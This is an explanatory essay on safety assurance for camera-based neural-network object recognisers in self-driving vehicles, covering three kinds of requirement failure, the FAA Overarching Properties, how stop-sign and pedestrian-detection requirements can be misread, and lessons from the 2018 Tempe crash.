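# Assuring camera-based object recognition in self-driving vehicles against misunderstood requirements, missing behaviour and unexpected behaviour

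## The camera recogniser and three ways it can fail its requirements

Most self-driving vehicle designs rely heavily on cameras to detect what is around the vehicle. Radar and laser sensors measure distance well, but the vehicle uses cameras to read signs and see the colour of traffic lights. Software then identifies the things on and beside the road from the camera images, usually with a deep neural network. Such a network applies many layers of simple arithmetic using millions of numerical settings, called weights, which are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. An object recogniser is a deep neural network that marks the objects in a camera image and names their class, such as pedestrian, car or stop sign. Technical papers usually call it an object detector.

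Before a self-driving vehicle carries passengers, somebody has to judge whether its recogniser is fit for the road. Engineers want assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that people can trust a system for its purpose. They set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The work starts from requirements, the written statements of what the recogniser must do. People may have misunderstood a requirement, the behaviour it calls for may be missing, or the network may do something that nobody requested.

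### From a camera frame to a list of objects

One camera image, or frame, is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels enters the network as about 6.2 million numbers. The early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and patches of colour, later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layers output candidates, from a few hundred to many thousands per frame depending on the design. Each candidate has a bounding box (four numbers that define a rectangle around the supposed object) and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every class the developers chose. A candidate on a stop sign might have a score of 0.91 for "stop sign", 0.05 for "speed limit sign" and almost nothing for the rest. These scores can be relied on as probabilities only if the developers have checked and adjusted them so that, for example, nine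 in ten candidates with a score of 0.9 are right.

Nearly all candidates are worthless, and the recogniser discards those that score below a threshold. Suppose the developers set it at 0.5. The recogniser then discards a real stop sign at dusk that scores 0.46, which is a missed detection, and keeps a restaurant's red signboard that scores 0.55 as a stop sign, which is a false detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 recovers the real sign but keeps the signboard and adds any other candidates scoring between 0.4 and 0.5. No threshold can keep the sign and remove the signboard, because the signboard scores higher. The threshold is a single number that a person sets outside the network, and the choice trades missed detections against false ones.

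The software also removes duplicate boxes, because the network often puts several on the same sign. It compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. When boxes of the same class have an IoU above a set limit, the software keeps only the one with the highest score. Testers also use IoU to decide whether a box is close enough to the object's true position, and 0.5 is a common pass mark.

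The steps so far treat each frame separately. A tracker links the frames. It predicts where every known object should appear in the next frame, matches new detections to those predictions, and passes a list of objects with positions and speeds to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. Trackers commonly wait for a few matching detections before they report an object, and keep it on the list for a few frames if the matches stop, so one bad frame has little effect. However, the vehicle keeps moving while the tracker waits. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, it travels about four metres in three frames.

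For this reason, a requirement is often better written for an encounter, meaning a single approach to one object that is visible over many frames, than for a single image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) takes a similar approach. The component should give the right class and a well-placed box within some number of frames of the object's "birth", when it first covers more than some number of pixels in the camera's view.

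### Why a trained network differs from ordinary software

In conventional safety software, engineers break a requirement on the whole system down into high-level requirements on the software, and these into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write the code. For example, if a car must not exceed the posted limit, a low-level requirement is to compare the car's speed with the limit, and some line of the program does this. If a test fails, engineers know where in the code to look. Testers also record which parts of the code their requirement-based tests have run, a measure called structural coverage. A branch that no such test reaches suggests that either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody requested.

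Neural networks upset this arrangement because developers can train the same generic network software to do two very different jobs, as Lennon and Ashmore (2017) pointed out in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*. The code does little more than repeated multiplication and addition, and the weights make it a recogniser of stop signs. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on example images. People have drawn boxes and written class names on these images, so the training data in effect state the requirements. According to Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, instructions determine the behaviour of a classical algorithm, while data determine the behaviour of a learned one. This complicates certification because, according to Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, neither a network's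 layers, neurons and weights nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that engineers could trace to particular requirements.

Structural coverage, which gives warning of unrequested behaviour in ordinary software, also fails for a recogniser. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage after one photograph would not show that the recogniser is free of unrequested behaviour.

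Developers cannot prevent these failures simply by writing better specifications, because nobody has a complete set of rules for turning six million pixel values into "stop sign" despite snow, glare and graffiti. If they could specify the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety application, as Banks and Ashmore (2019) observe in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats this freedom from explicit specification as both a strength of neural networks and a source of trouble, since the intended, specified and implemented behaviour can then differ.

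### Three kinds of failure

The three types of failure come from *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content* (Ashmore and Sharp, 2022), which argues that assurance must protect against requirements that the developer and user understand differently, expected behaviour that is missing, and unexpected behaviour. Ashmore and Sharp, who both worked at Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, wanted a short list of dangers that would apply to any programmable technology, from ordinary processors to quantum computers. One of their worked examples is a deep neural network that recognises objects in a vehicle's camera images.

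A misunderstood requirement is one that, as written or as translated into data and metrics, does not match what the people concerned need. Suppose the requirement is "recognise stop signs". The road authority means both the octagonal plates on posts and the paddles that road workers hold up, but the people who label the images mark only the plates. The recogniser learns to ignore paddles, and it passes every test because the test images are labelled the same way. Ashmore and Sharp mention only a difference in understanding between user and developer, but a requirement that both understood the same way and both got wrong causes the same harm and belongs in the same class.

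Expected behaviour is missing when the recogniser doesn't do something its requirements call for. For example, the requirement covers stop signs at night in rain, but in those conditions the recogniser's score stays at 0.3 for the whole approach. This is below the detection threshold, so the recogniser never reports the sign.

Unexpected behaviour means outputs, or a dependence on image features, that no requirement calls for. For example, a recogniser might report a stop sign when a billboard shows a photograph of one. Another might find real signs reliably but rely on the post beneath them, which does no harm and goes unnoticed until a sign is hung from a cable.

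Ashmore and Sharp define the last two kinds of failure, respectively, as behaviour that is a strict subset of the requirements and behaviour that is a strict superset. A trained recogniser will usually lack some required behaviour and also have some that is not required, so it fits neither definition. Their looser phrases, "some expected behaviour is not present" and "some unexpected behaviour is present", are better definitions because both can be true at once.

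The difference between the kinds decides which checks can find them. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short public guide, defines verification as checking against a specification ("did we build the thing right?") and validation as checking against an end user's need ("did we build the right thing?"). Verification can find missing behaviour, since the specification tells testers what to look for. It cannot find a misunderstood requirement, because the recogniser agrees with the specification; that takes validation. Unexpected behaviour can get past both, because it appears neither in the specification nor in anyone's account of what they need, and somebody has to go looking for it. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation set" for images they hold back to compare versions of a network during development. That is a different use of the word,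 and good results on such a set are no proof that the network meets a user's need.)

Safety engineers divided failures in a similar way before neural networks became a concern. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) distilled the existing software standards into what engineers now call the "4+1" principles. Engineers should define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards (principle 1), preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail (2), show that the software satisfies them (3), and identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software (4). The "+1" is that confidence that these principles have been met should be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. Principles 1 and 2 guard against misunderstood requirements, principle 3 against missing behaviour and principle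 4 against unexpected behaviour.

Two of their aviation cases illustrate the distinction. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and failed to slow down. The safety requirement that the air brakes and reverse thrust work only on the ground was sound. But the software treated the aircraft as on the ground only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the air brakes alone, the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, with weight on one leg and the wheel sliding on water, so neither condition held. Two people died, although the software had done what its detailed requirements prescribed. The Boeing 777 that left Perth in 2005 is a case of unexpected behaviour. Its software had correctly excluded a faulty accelerometer years earlier, but after a restart it no longer treated the part as faulty. When the backup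 failed, the software started using the faulty accelerometer again, which no requirement had called for. The pilot got the aircraft home by disengaging the autopilot.

How much of this applies to learned software is uncertain. Banks and Ashmore judged in 2019 that, with the practices of the time, machine learning could adequately satisfy only principle 1 and the "+1". Engineers cannot write out the exact behaviour in low-level requirements (2), assure it fully by verification (3), or predict it well enough to find the hazards (4). Lennon and Ashmore had looked for ways to extend the principles. By 2022 Ashmore and Sharp preferred their own list for new technologies, arguing that many people tie the principles too closely to traceable, hierarchical requirements.

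### The Overarching Properties

Aviation regulators reached much the same division by a different route. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, held a workshop to reduce the many assurance objectives for aircraft systems, software and electronics to a few properties, at first called "meta-objectives". (One later paper dates the workshop to 2005, probably by mistake, since follow-up meetings took place in April and July 2016.) A public presentation in Texas in September 2016 drew both anger and enthusiasm. The working group then tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product had the properties, but abandoned that approach after case studies in 2018 exposed its deficiencies. It turned to explicit written arguments instead, and settled the text in April 2019.

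The result is three Overarching Properties, which the NASA document *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains. Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including what they need the product not to do, and the defined intended behaviour is the record of it, typically a set of requirements. Correctness means that the implementation "is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" in all foreseeable normal and abnormal conditions. Innocuity means that if some "part of the implementation" goes beyond what the defined intended behaviour calls for, it must have "no unacceptable impact", that is, none that compromises the safety assessment. The group deliberately kept the words requirements, verification and validation out of the statements,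 because people tend to ignore a written definition of a word they think they already know.

A misunderstood requirement is a failure of Intent, missing expected behaviour is a failure of Correctness, and harmful unexpected behaviour is a failure of Innocuity. The match is close but not exact. Innocuity allows harmless unexpected behaviour, whereas Ashmore and Sharp count all unexpected behaviour. Correctness also covers prohibitions. If the requirements limit false stop signs, a recogniser that exceeds the limit fails Correctness, even though it reports too much rather than too little.

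In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway insist that the three properties are a new expression of old principles, and they find them in the car industry's standards too. They match Intent and Correctness to ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, and Innocuity to SOTIF, which deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The SOTIF match is rough because, by their own description, SOTIF also covers insufficient specifications, and an insufficient specification is a misunderstood requirement. More basically, Holloway acknowledges that the three properties are only assumed to be enough to justify approval, which nobody had conclusively demonstrated when he wrote.

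Innocuity is the hard property to show for a neural network. It exists mainly because manufacturers reuse components of which they need only a part, and because design decisions add requirements nobody stated at the outset. In ordinary software, an engineer can identify the unused part, then show that it is harmless or remove it. In a recogniser, the weights that respond to red, straight edges and white lettering help to detect both the real stop sign and the false one on the billboard, so an engineer cannot isolate a part that the intended behaviour does not need.

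The property can still apply if "part of the implementation" is replaced by "part of the behaviour", meaning some set of images and what the network does with them. But the search then runs over images, and even at a modest 640 by 640 pixels, the number of possible colour images has almost three million digits. The wording of Innocuity, unlike that of Correctness, also does not limit the search to foreseeable conditions.

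One result seems to count against this. In one case study that Daw and Holloway list, a network estimates the health of a battery in an aircraft power supply, and Innocuity was the only property the engineers established. Their data were not representative enough to show Intent and Correctness in full. Innocuity was probably easier to establish because it concerns only harm, and a system can tolerate a wrong battery estimate more easily than a misread road sign. Input size also matters. In 2023 Cofer expected that engineers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour for networks that take a handful of bounded sensor readings, but he excluded images from that group. Work on cameras has continued since, including an FAA-funded set of arguments by Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*.

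### Sorting a failure

An assessor can sort most failures by comparing the recogniser's output with the requirement as it stood before the test. If the output meets the written requirement and is still harmful, the requirement was misunderstood. If a required output is absent, expected behaviour is missing. If the recogniser shows an output or a dependency that no requirement calls for, the behaviour is unexpected. The assessor should check every failure for all three, since more than one can apply.

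The rule's result depends on how the requirement is written. If the text is "recognise all stop signs", failing to recognise the worker's paddle counts as missing behaviour; if it is "recognise octagonal signs on posts", the same failure reveals a misunderstood requirement. A requirement to recognise 99% of stop signs per encounter permits one failure in a hundred, so one missed sign does not breach it. The assessor has to compare the observed failure rate with the permitted rate, and if the permitted rate is itself dangerous, the fault lies in the requirement.

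The recogniser could report a stop sign as a 50 mph speed limit sign, which Dstl uses as its example of an error to avoid at all costs. In this example, the box is in the right place and the score is high. Expected behaviour is missing because the recogniser did not output "stop sign", and its behaviour is also unexpected because it output "speed limit 50", which nobody requested. Testers would usually score this as one missed detection and one false detection. Missing the stop sign removes a reason to brake, and the false speed limit may add a reason to accelerate.

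A misunderstood requirement can also be part of the problem. Suppose the recogniser is required to classify 98% of signs correctly, and it achieves 98.5%, with most of its errors on stop signs. It meets the requirement but is dangerous, so the percentage was the wrong thing to require. Ashmore and Sharp would classify this failure differently. They point out that mistaking a pedestrian for a road marking is likely to be worse than mistaking a 50 mph sign for a 30 mph one, and they treat a network that makes both errors equally often as lacking expected behaviour. That is right if somebody has written down which errors matter most. Otherwise the fault is in the requirement, and retraining the network against it won't fix the problem.

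Treating the misread sign as two failures, a missed stop sign and a falsely reported speed limit, also guards against fixing only one of them. Developers might retrain the recogniser until it no longer reports a speed limit at that junction, and find that it now reports nothing there. The unexpected behaviour would be gone, but the recogniser would still miss the stop sign.

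## Writing down what must be recognised, and checking it is what is meant

A requirement on a recogniser starts from something that could go wrong on the road, such as the vehicle driving through a stop sign and hitting a car on the main road. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide which part of the vehicle must deal with each one, and restate the recogniser's part in terms that suit a neural network. Then they check that the restated requirement still covers the original danger. The meaning can change at any of these steps, and verifying the recogniser against the written requirement will not reveal the change.

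### From a road hazard to the recogniser

The car industry usually begins with the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262. Engineers list the ways a function can go wrong and the situations in which this could hurt someone. They rate each combination for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether a driver could still prevent the harm). In a vehicle without a driver, controllability gets the worst rating almost automatically. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D calls for the strictest development. Each hazard then gets a safety goal, a short statement of what the vehicle must achieve or avoid.

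Camera recognition also has to cope with people who cause errors on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a sign. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) therefore combines the safety analysis with a security analysis, which rates each attack by its impact and feasibility. Both analyses describe the system as a network that takes camera images and passes a list of objects to the planner. They then go through five known weaknesses of deep networks: poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, heavy computation, opacity, implausible outputs such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and sensitivity to small changes in the image. The last weakness creates a safety hazard, because the vehicle could crash after misclassifying a manipulated object. It also creates a security threat, because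 an attacker could put a sticker on a vehicle so that the network detects no vehicle and treats the road as empty. The paper rates this threat as high risk, although the attacker has to get physically close.

Analysing safety and security together is useful because the same weakness can rank differently for each. Pavlitska and her co-authors consider implausible outputs a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security one, since an attacker can provoke them. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts behind them. Their safety goals are also too vague for a tester to use. One is to detect and classify objects reliably in varied and previously unseen scenarios, but it gives no distance, detection rate or list of objects. All five weaknesses are ways for a network to fall short of a sound requirement, so an analysis that starts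 from them will not reveal that the requirement itself is wrong. Somebody also has to start from the situations a vehicle will meet on the road.

The next step is allocation, in which engineers decide how much of each safety goal falls to the recogniser. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example with stop signs. They start from the requirement that the vehicle obey all traffic signs, then ask how many stop signs per 1,000 miles it could acceptably miss, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs it meets in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera's frame rate and the design of the decision software determine how many frames with a detection the vehicle needs per sign. The vehicle's top speed and its worst-case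 braking determine how far away it must detect the sign. From these factors they derive three requirements:

- SR1: the recogniser correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

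SR2 exists because a vehicle that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision, and SR3 because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to vehicles that are leaving. The three requirements illustrate a method and do not specify a real vehicle. They look precise, and most engineers would probably accept them on first reading.

### What the three requirements permit

The 80 metres in SR1 is enough only up to a certain speed, which SR1 does not state. A vehicle travelling at *v* metres per second, with a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of *a*, needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. With a delay of 1 second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², 80 metres is enough up to about 69 km/h. At 100 km/h the vehicle needs about 156 metres, so a recogniser that satisfies SR1 can still report the sign far too late. If snow limits braking to 2 m/s², 80 metres is enough only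 up to about 58 km/h. Whether the distance is safe depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, so the requirement should state the speed and road surface it assumes.

SR1 also covers every sign "within 80 metres", including those hidden behind a parked lorry or round a bend, so the recogniser cannot meet it. If a sign comes into view only at 40 metres, the safe response is to approach more slowly. That duty belongs to the planner or the map, but SR1 doesn't assign it. The words "planned path" cause a similar problem, because a network that receives only pixels has no information about the route. Some other component must decide whether a sign applies to the vehicle, and it needs its own requirement.

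The 95% in SR1 could apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled together. "Any stop sign" suggests that the recogniser must detect each sign in 95% of that sign's frames. But a tester with a large set of labelled images will find it natural to pool all the frames and compute one percentage. On the pooled reading, a recogniser satisfies SR1 even if it never detects one sign in twenty, provided it detects the other nineteen in every frame and all the signs have the same number of frames. If the hazard analysis allowed one missed sign in 2,000, and a vehicle with this recogniser met 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would drive through ten of them, a hundred times the permitted rate.

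Even on the stricter reading, the percentage gives too much weight to easy frames. Suppose the test images come from a car that approaches a sign at 50 km/h, brakes at 3 m/s², stops just short of it and waits for a minute with the sign in view. At 30 frames a second, the car records about 2,040 frames within 80 metres of the sign, of which 1,800 show it close up. The recogniser can miss the sign in the first 102 frames and still reach 95%. By then the car is about 33 metres from the sign, but a self-driving vehicle at that speed would have needed to recognise it by 46 metres.

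SR2 has the same two readings in reverse. Taken literally, the chance of a false stop sign must be below 1% in each frame, including a frame that shows a billboard with a stop sign on it. A tester who averages over all frames can pass a network that mistakes the billboard for a real sign. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate allows up to 18 false frames a minute. The tracker would ignore these if they were scattered singly, but false detections tend to come in runs, because whatever fooled the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. The same rate allows a false sign to last three seconds once every five minutes, and three seconds is long enough for a vehicle to start braking on an open road.

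The 1.2 metres in SR3 could be measured sideways or along the road. Sideways, the limit is loose. A stop sign is about 0.75 metres wide, so a box that lies entirely beside it would pass. Along the road, the limit is extremely tight for a camera on its own. If the vehicle estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, an error of 1.2 metres at 80 metres corresponds to an error of 1.5% in the size of the box, which is less than a third of a pixel when the sign appears 19 pixels wide. A vehicle with laser sensors or a detailed map would not get the distance this way, so the engineers have to settle the allocation before they can say whether SR3 is a sensible requirement for the recogniser.

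### One score in place of three requirements

Developers train and compare recognisers with standard machine-learning metrics, so Paterson and colleagues translate SR1, SR2 and SR3 into a machine-learning requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for stop signs. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the recogniser reports. Only boxes that reach the IoU pass mark count as correct. Lowering the confidence threshold trades precision for recall. Average precision summarises that trade-off as a number between 0 and 1, and mAP is its mean over all classes, though stop signs are the only class here. MLR2 requires the same score across stated ranges of weather, light, obstruction and damage.

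The score does combine missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, as Paterson and colleagues point out. But a score of 0.90 does not guarantee any of the three requirements:

- A recogniser that finds 90% of the sign images without a single false detection, and never finds the other 10% at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It breaks SR1, which requires 95%.
- Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames, 900 of them with a sign. A recogniser finds all 900 and reports a false sign in two of the 100 empty frames. Its average precision is above 0.98 whatever scores the false signs have. But its false detection rate on empty frames is 2%, twice what SR2 permits, because precision compares false detections with true ones and takes no account of the number of empty frames.
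- A box centred on the sign but only 71% of its true width and height has an IoU of about 0.5 and can pass. A vehicle that judged distance by size would place a sign 80 metres away at about 113 metres, which is 33 metres out.

MLR1 also does not specify the threshold the recogniser will use on the road. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one.

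Paterson and colleagues anticipate the objection and say that developers must justify the 0.90 by showing that a recogniser that reaches it satisfies all three component requirements, which they say requires calculating real distances from the development images. They are right, but much of the safety argument then depends on a justification that the example does not include. They also get one implication backwards. They propose to show that an overlap that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3, but the safety case needs the converse, that every violation of SR3 is also a violation of the mAP requirement. Otherwise a recogniser could pass MLR1 while placing signs metres from where they stand, as the undersized box does.

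It is simpler to keep mAP as a development tool and test the recogniser directly against SR1 to SR3, once their wording is sound. This takes more work, because testers need distances, tracked signs and plenty of empty road, all of which ordinary image collections often lack.

### Experts, intent and a recogniser that barely passes

Paterson and colleagues name two common ways to check the translated requirements, which are review by domain experts and simulation of a system that obeys them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety argument templates for Dstl, say the check should establish that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Requirements are complete if they cover all the hazards the analysis identified, which a table matching each requirement to its hazards can show. They are valid if satisfying them would bring the risk down to a tolerable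 level, and as low as is reasonably practicable. SR1 is not well-defined, because two testers can read it differently, and it is not valid, because one of those readings is dangerous.

Reviewers need something more specific to check than general soundness. In a 2019 post for the University of York, *The importance of intent*, Ashmore suggests asking what a requirement was for and then listing the cases in which that purpose must hold. His example is the rule from the Warsaw accident that reverse thrust should work only on the ground. The cases include a broken weight switch, a crosswind and a wet runway. For each case, developers of a learned component should ask how their training data and tests cover it.

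A vehicle needs to recognise stop signs so that it stops wherever the law requires a driver to stop at a sign. The list of what it must recognise would then include a road worker's paddle, a temporary sign on a trailer, a sign with stickers on it, a sign bent round to face the wrong road, and a sign seen through a dirty lens. Some of these will turn out to be somebody else's responsibility. Writing and reviewing the list requires only people who know the roads, with no network or images. Reviewers are less likely to catch mistakes in numbers, because few could tell that "95% of frames" may mean ten missed signs in 1,000 miles. Reviewers from one company may also share the same wrong assumption.

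Simulation is better suited to checking the numbers. The engineers replace the recogniser in a simulated vehicle with a stand-in that makes errors at the rate the requirement permits, and watch what the vehicle does. The result depends on how they distribute the errors. If the stand-in drops 5% of frames at random, the chance of three misses in a row is about one in 8,000 at any point. The tracker bridges such gaps and the vehicle stops at every sign. If the stand-in instead drops every frame for one sign in twenty, which is also 5%, the vehicle drives through the sign on about 100 of 2,000 approaches. Both stand-ins satisfy the pooled SR1. The engineers should therefore simulate the worst recogniser that the wording permits, because a typical one would make almost any requirement look adequate.

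Simulation can also miss problems, because the simulated world contains only the situations that somebody put into it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that requirements can be invalid because of wrong assumptions about other people's behaviour, such as the assumption that pedestrians always use the dedicated crossings. If the simulated pedestrians also always use the crossings, testing in simulation will not reveal the mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues add that people may change their behaviour in response to autonomous vehicles, so a valid assumption can become invalid after release.

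### Writing the requirement for each approach

A requirement written for each approach, or encounter, avoids most of these misreadings. The hazard is one vehicle failing to stop at one sign, so the unit of success should be one approach to one sign. Suppose the ODD limits the vehicle to 60 km/h on dry or damp roads, with the same 1-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². The vehicle then needs 63 metres to stop. The requirement could divide the approach into bands, with illustrative numbers:

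| Distance to the sign | What the recogniser must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 63 m | Report a stop sign in at least four of some five consecutive frames | The vehicle can still stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| 63 to 20 m | Keep reporting it as a stop sign, with no gap longer than three frames | The tracker keeps the sign on its list |
| Under 20 m | Keep reporting it, with the box no more than 0.4 m to either side of the sign | The vehicle can tell which lane or road the sign is for |

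An approach fails if the recogniser does not meet every line of the table. The hazard analysis sets the permitted failure rate, say one approach in 2,000. A tester can no longer offset poor results in early frames with good results in close ones, or poor results on one sign with good results on another. People can also raise specific objections to the table that they could not raise to "95%", for example that the first band lasts only about a second at 60 km/h, or that a sign first visible at 50 metres needs its own rule.

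False detections need a different unit, because there is no real sign to encounter. A limit per distance driven reflects the hazard better, for example at most one false stop sign lasting more than three frames per 10,000 miles. The vehicle's occupants and the driver behind experience a phantom stop as one event, however many frames the false detection lasts. Developers would probably want separate limits for slow streets and fast roads, since a sudden stop is more dangerous on a fast road.

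Counting approaches instead of frames means that testers need more data. A test of one million frames may contain only a few thousand approaches, and the permitted failure rate determines how many approaches the testers need. Frame-level figures remain useful during development because they quickly show whether a change to the network helped, but the safety claim should rest on approaches.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

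Five years before the stop-sign example, several of the same researchers had written requirements closer to this form. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a vehicle that must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. The vehicle has a stereo camera that takes 30 frames a second, and it drives in daylight on British roads in variable weather. When the vehicle is 50 metres from the crossing, the recogniser must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within one metre of it, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It should not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.

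Readers can check the stopping distance of around 50 metres because Gauerhof and colleagues state the speed they assume, 60 km/h, and the braking rate, a loss of about 20 km/h every second on a damp road. Braking at that rate takes about 25 metres. The other 25 metres are 1.5 seconds of travel, which is a reasonable allowance for the recogniser, the planner and the brakes, but this allowance is not stated in the requirement. If a slower network and a longer tracking delay later used up those 1.5 seconds, there would be no margin left. The assumed braking is also hard, at 5.6 m/s². With the gentler 3 m/s² and a 1-second delay, the vehicle would need 63 metres.

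A limit of one miss in five frames allows more misses than SR1's one in twenty, but it is safer in one respect if it applies to every run of five frames, because the recogniser can then never miss a pedestrian twice in a row. The reason given for the limit is that the software after the recogniser ignores changes that last a single frame, so a single miss does no harm. If testers instead apply the limit to the whole approach, 20 misses in 100 frames could come together, and at 60 km/h the vehicle would travel 11 metres without seeing the pedestrian. The wording "in any five consecutive frames" would have ruled out this second reading.

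Gauerhof and colleagues trained a recogniser but could not check this requirement, because they had no software to follow each pedestrian from frame to frame. They reported the log-average miss rate instead, a standard score that averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false detection rates. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These are poor results, but they cannot be converted into a number of misses in five frames for one person. The same gap exists between mAP and SR1, and here it left the requirement closest to the hazard without any evidence.

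To keep the scenario concrete, they also assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. They state this openly, and a worked example needs limits. But a recogniser could meet every requirement on their list and the vehicle could still hit someone crossing between junctions, as a test vehicle had done two years earlier.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. With a 1-second delay before braking at 3 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 85 metres.

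The system did not brake for her. It first classified her as a vehicle, from radar data. Over the next four seconds, using data from the lidar, a laser sensor, it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Every time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was, so its predictions kept placing her outside the car's path as she walked steadily into it. It recognised the collision course only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

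The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. The NTSB's earlier factual document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The final report is more careful, treating the failure to classify her as a limitation to be expected in an experimental system and the missing jaywalking goal as a separate limitation.

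Under the definitions used so far, the Tempe system had two of the three kinds of failure. It classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so expected behaviour was missing. The design left out people who cross between junctions, so the requirement was misunderstood. A better classifier would have fixed the first failure, but the software would still have had no basis for predicting that a pedestrian would cross there until she had moved far enough to show that she was crossing.

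People around the project knew enough to correct the assumption. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. The vehicles' operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. Next to the crash site, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and signs telling pedestrians not to cross. A review that included the operators, or a walk along the route, would probably have added jaywalkers to the list of cases.

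The crash is weaker evidence about camera recognition. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data, but every classification in the published timeline came from radar or lidar. The assumption about pedestrians was also not the only cause. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction. After the crash, Uber made the software treat jaywalking as a possible goal, keep an object's history when its class changes, and brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber tested these changes together, the simulation does not show how much the jaywalking goal contributed.

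The Tempe crash suggests adding a line on class stability to the table of bands for a camera recogniser. The car's sensors detected an object almost continuously for more than five seconds, so a requirement only to detect something would have been met. The class assigned to the object must also remain stable, or the downstream components must cope when it changes. Whoever allocates the requirements has to choose one of these and write it down.

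### When there is no separate recogniser

The requirements discussed so far apply to the output of a separate recogniser, but several developers have moved away from this design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that in a modular system one component passes bounding boxes to the next, whereas an end-to-end system learns the whole task jointly, from sensor data to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task, and that Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but said that writing human values into code had proved very difficult.

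ISO 26262 processes assume that engineers divide the system into functions, each with requirements that they can verify. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) notes, in explaining why production cars still use modules, that a modular design meets this assumption more naturally than a single network. A network that turns pixels directly into steering commands never reports a stop sign, so it has no output to which SR1 could apply.

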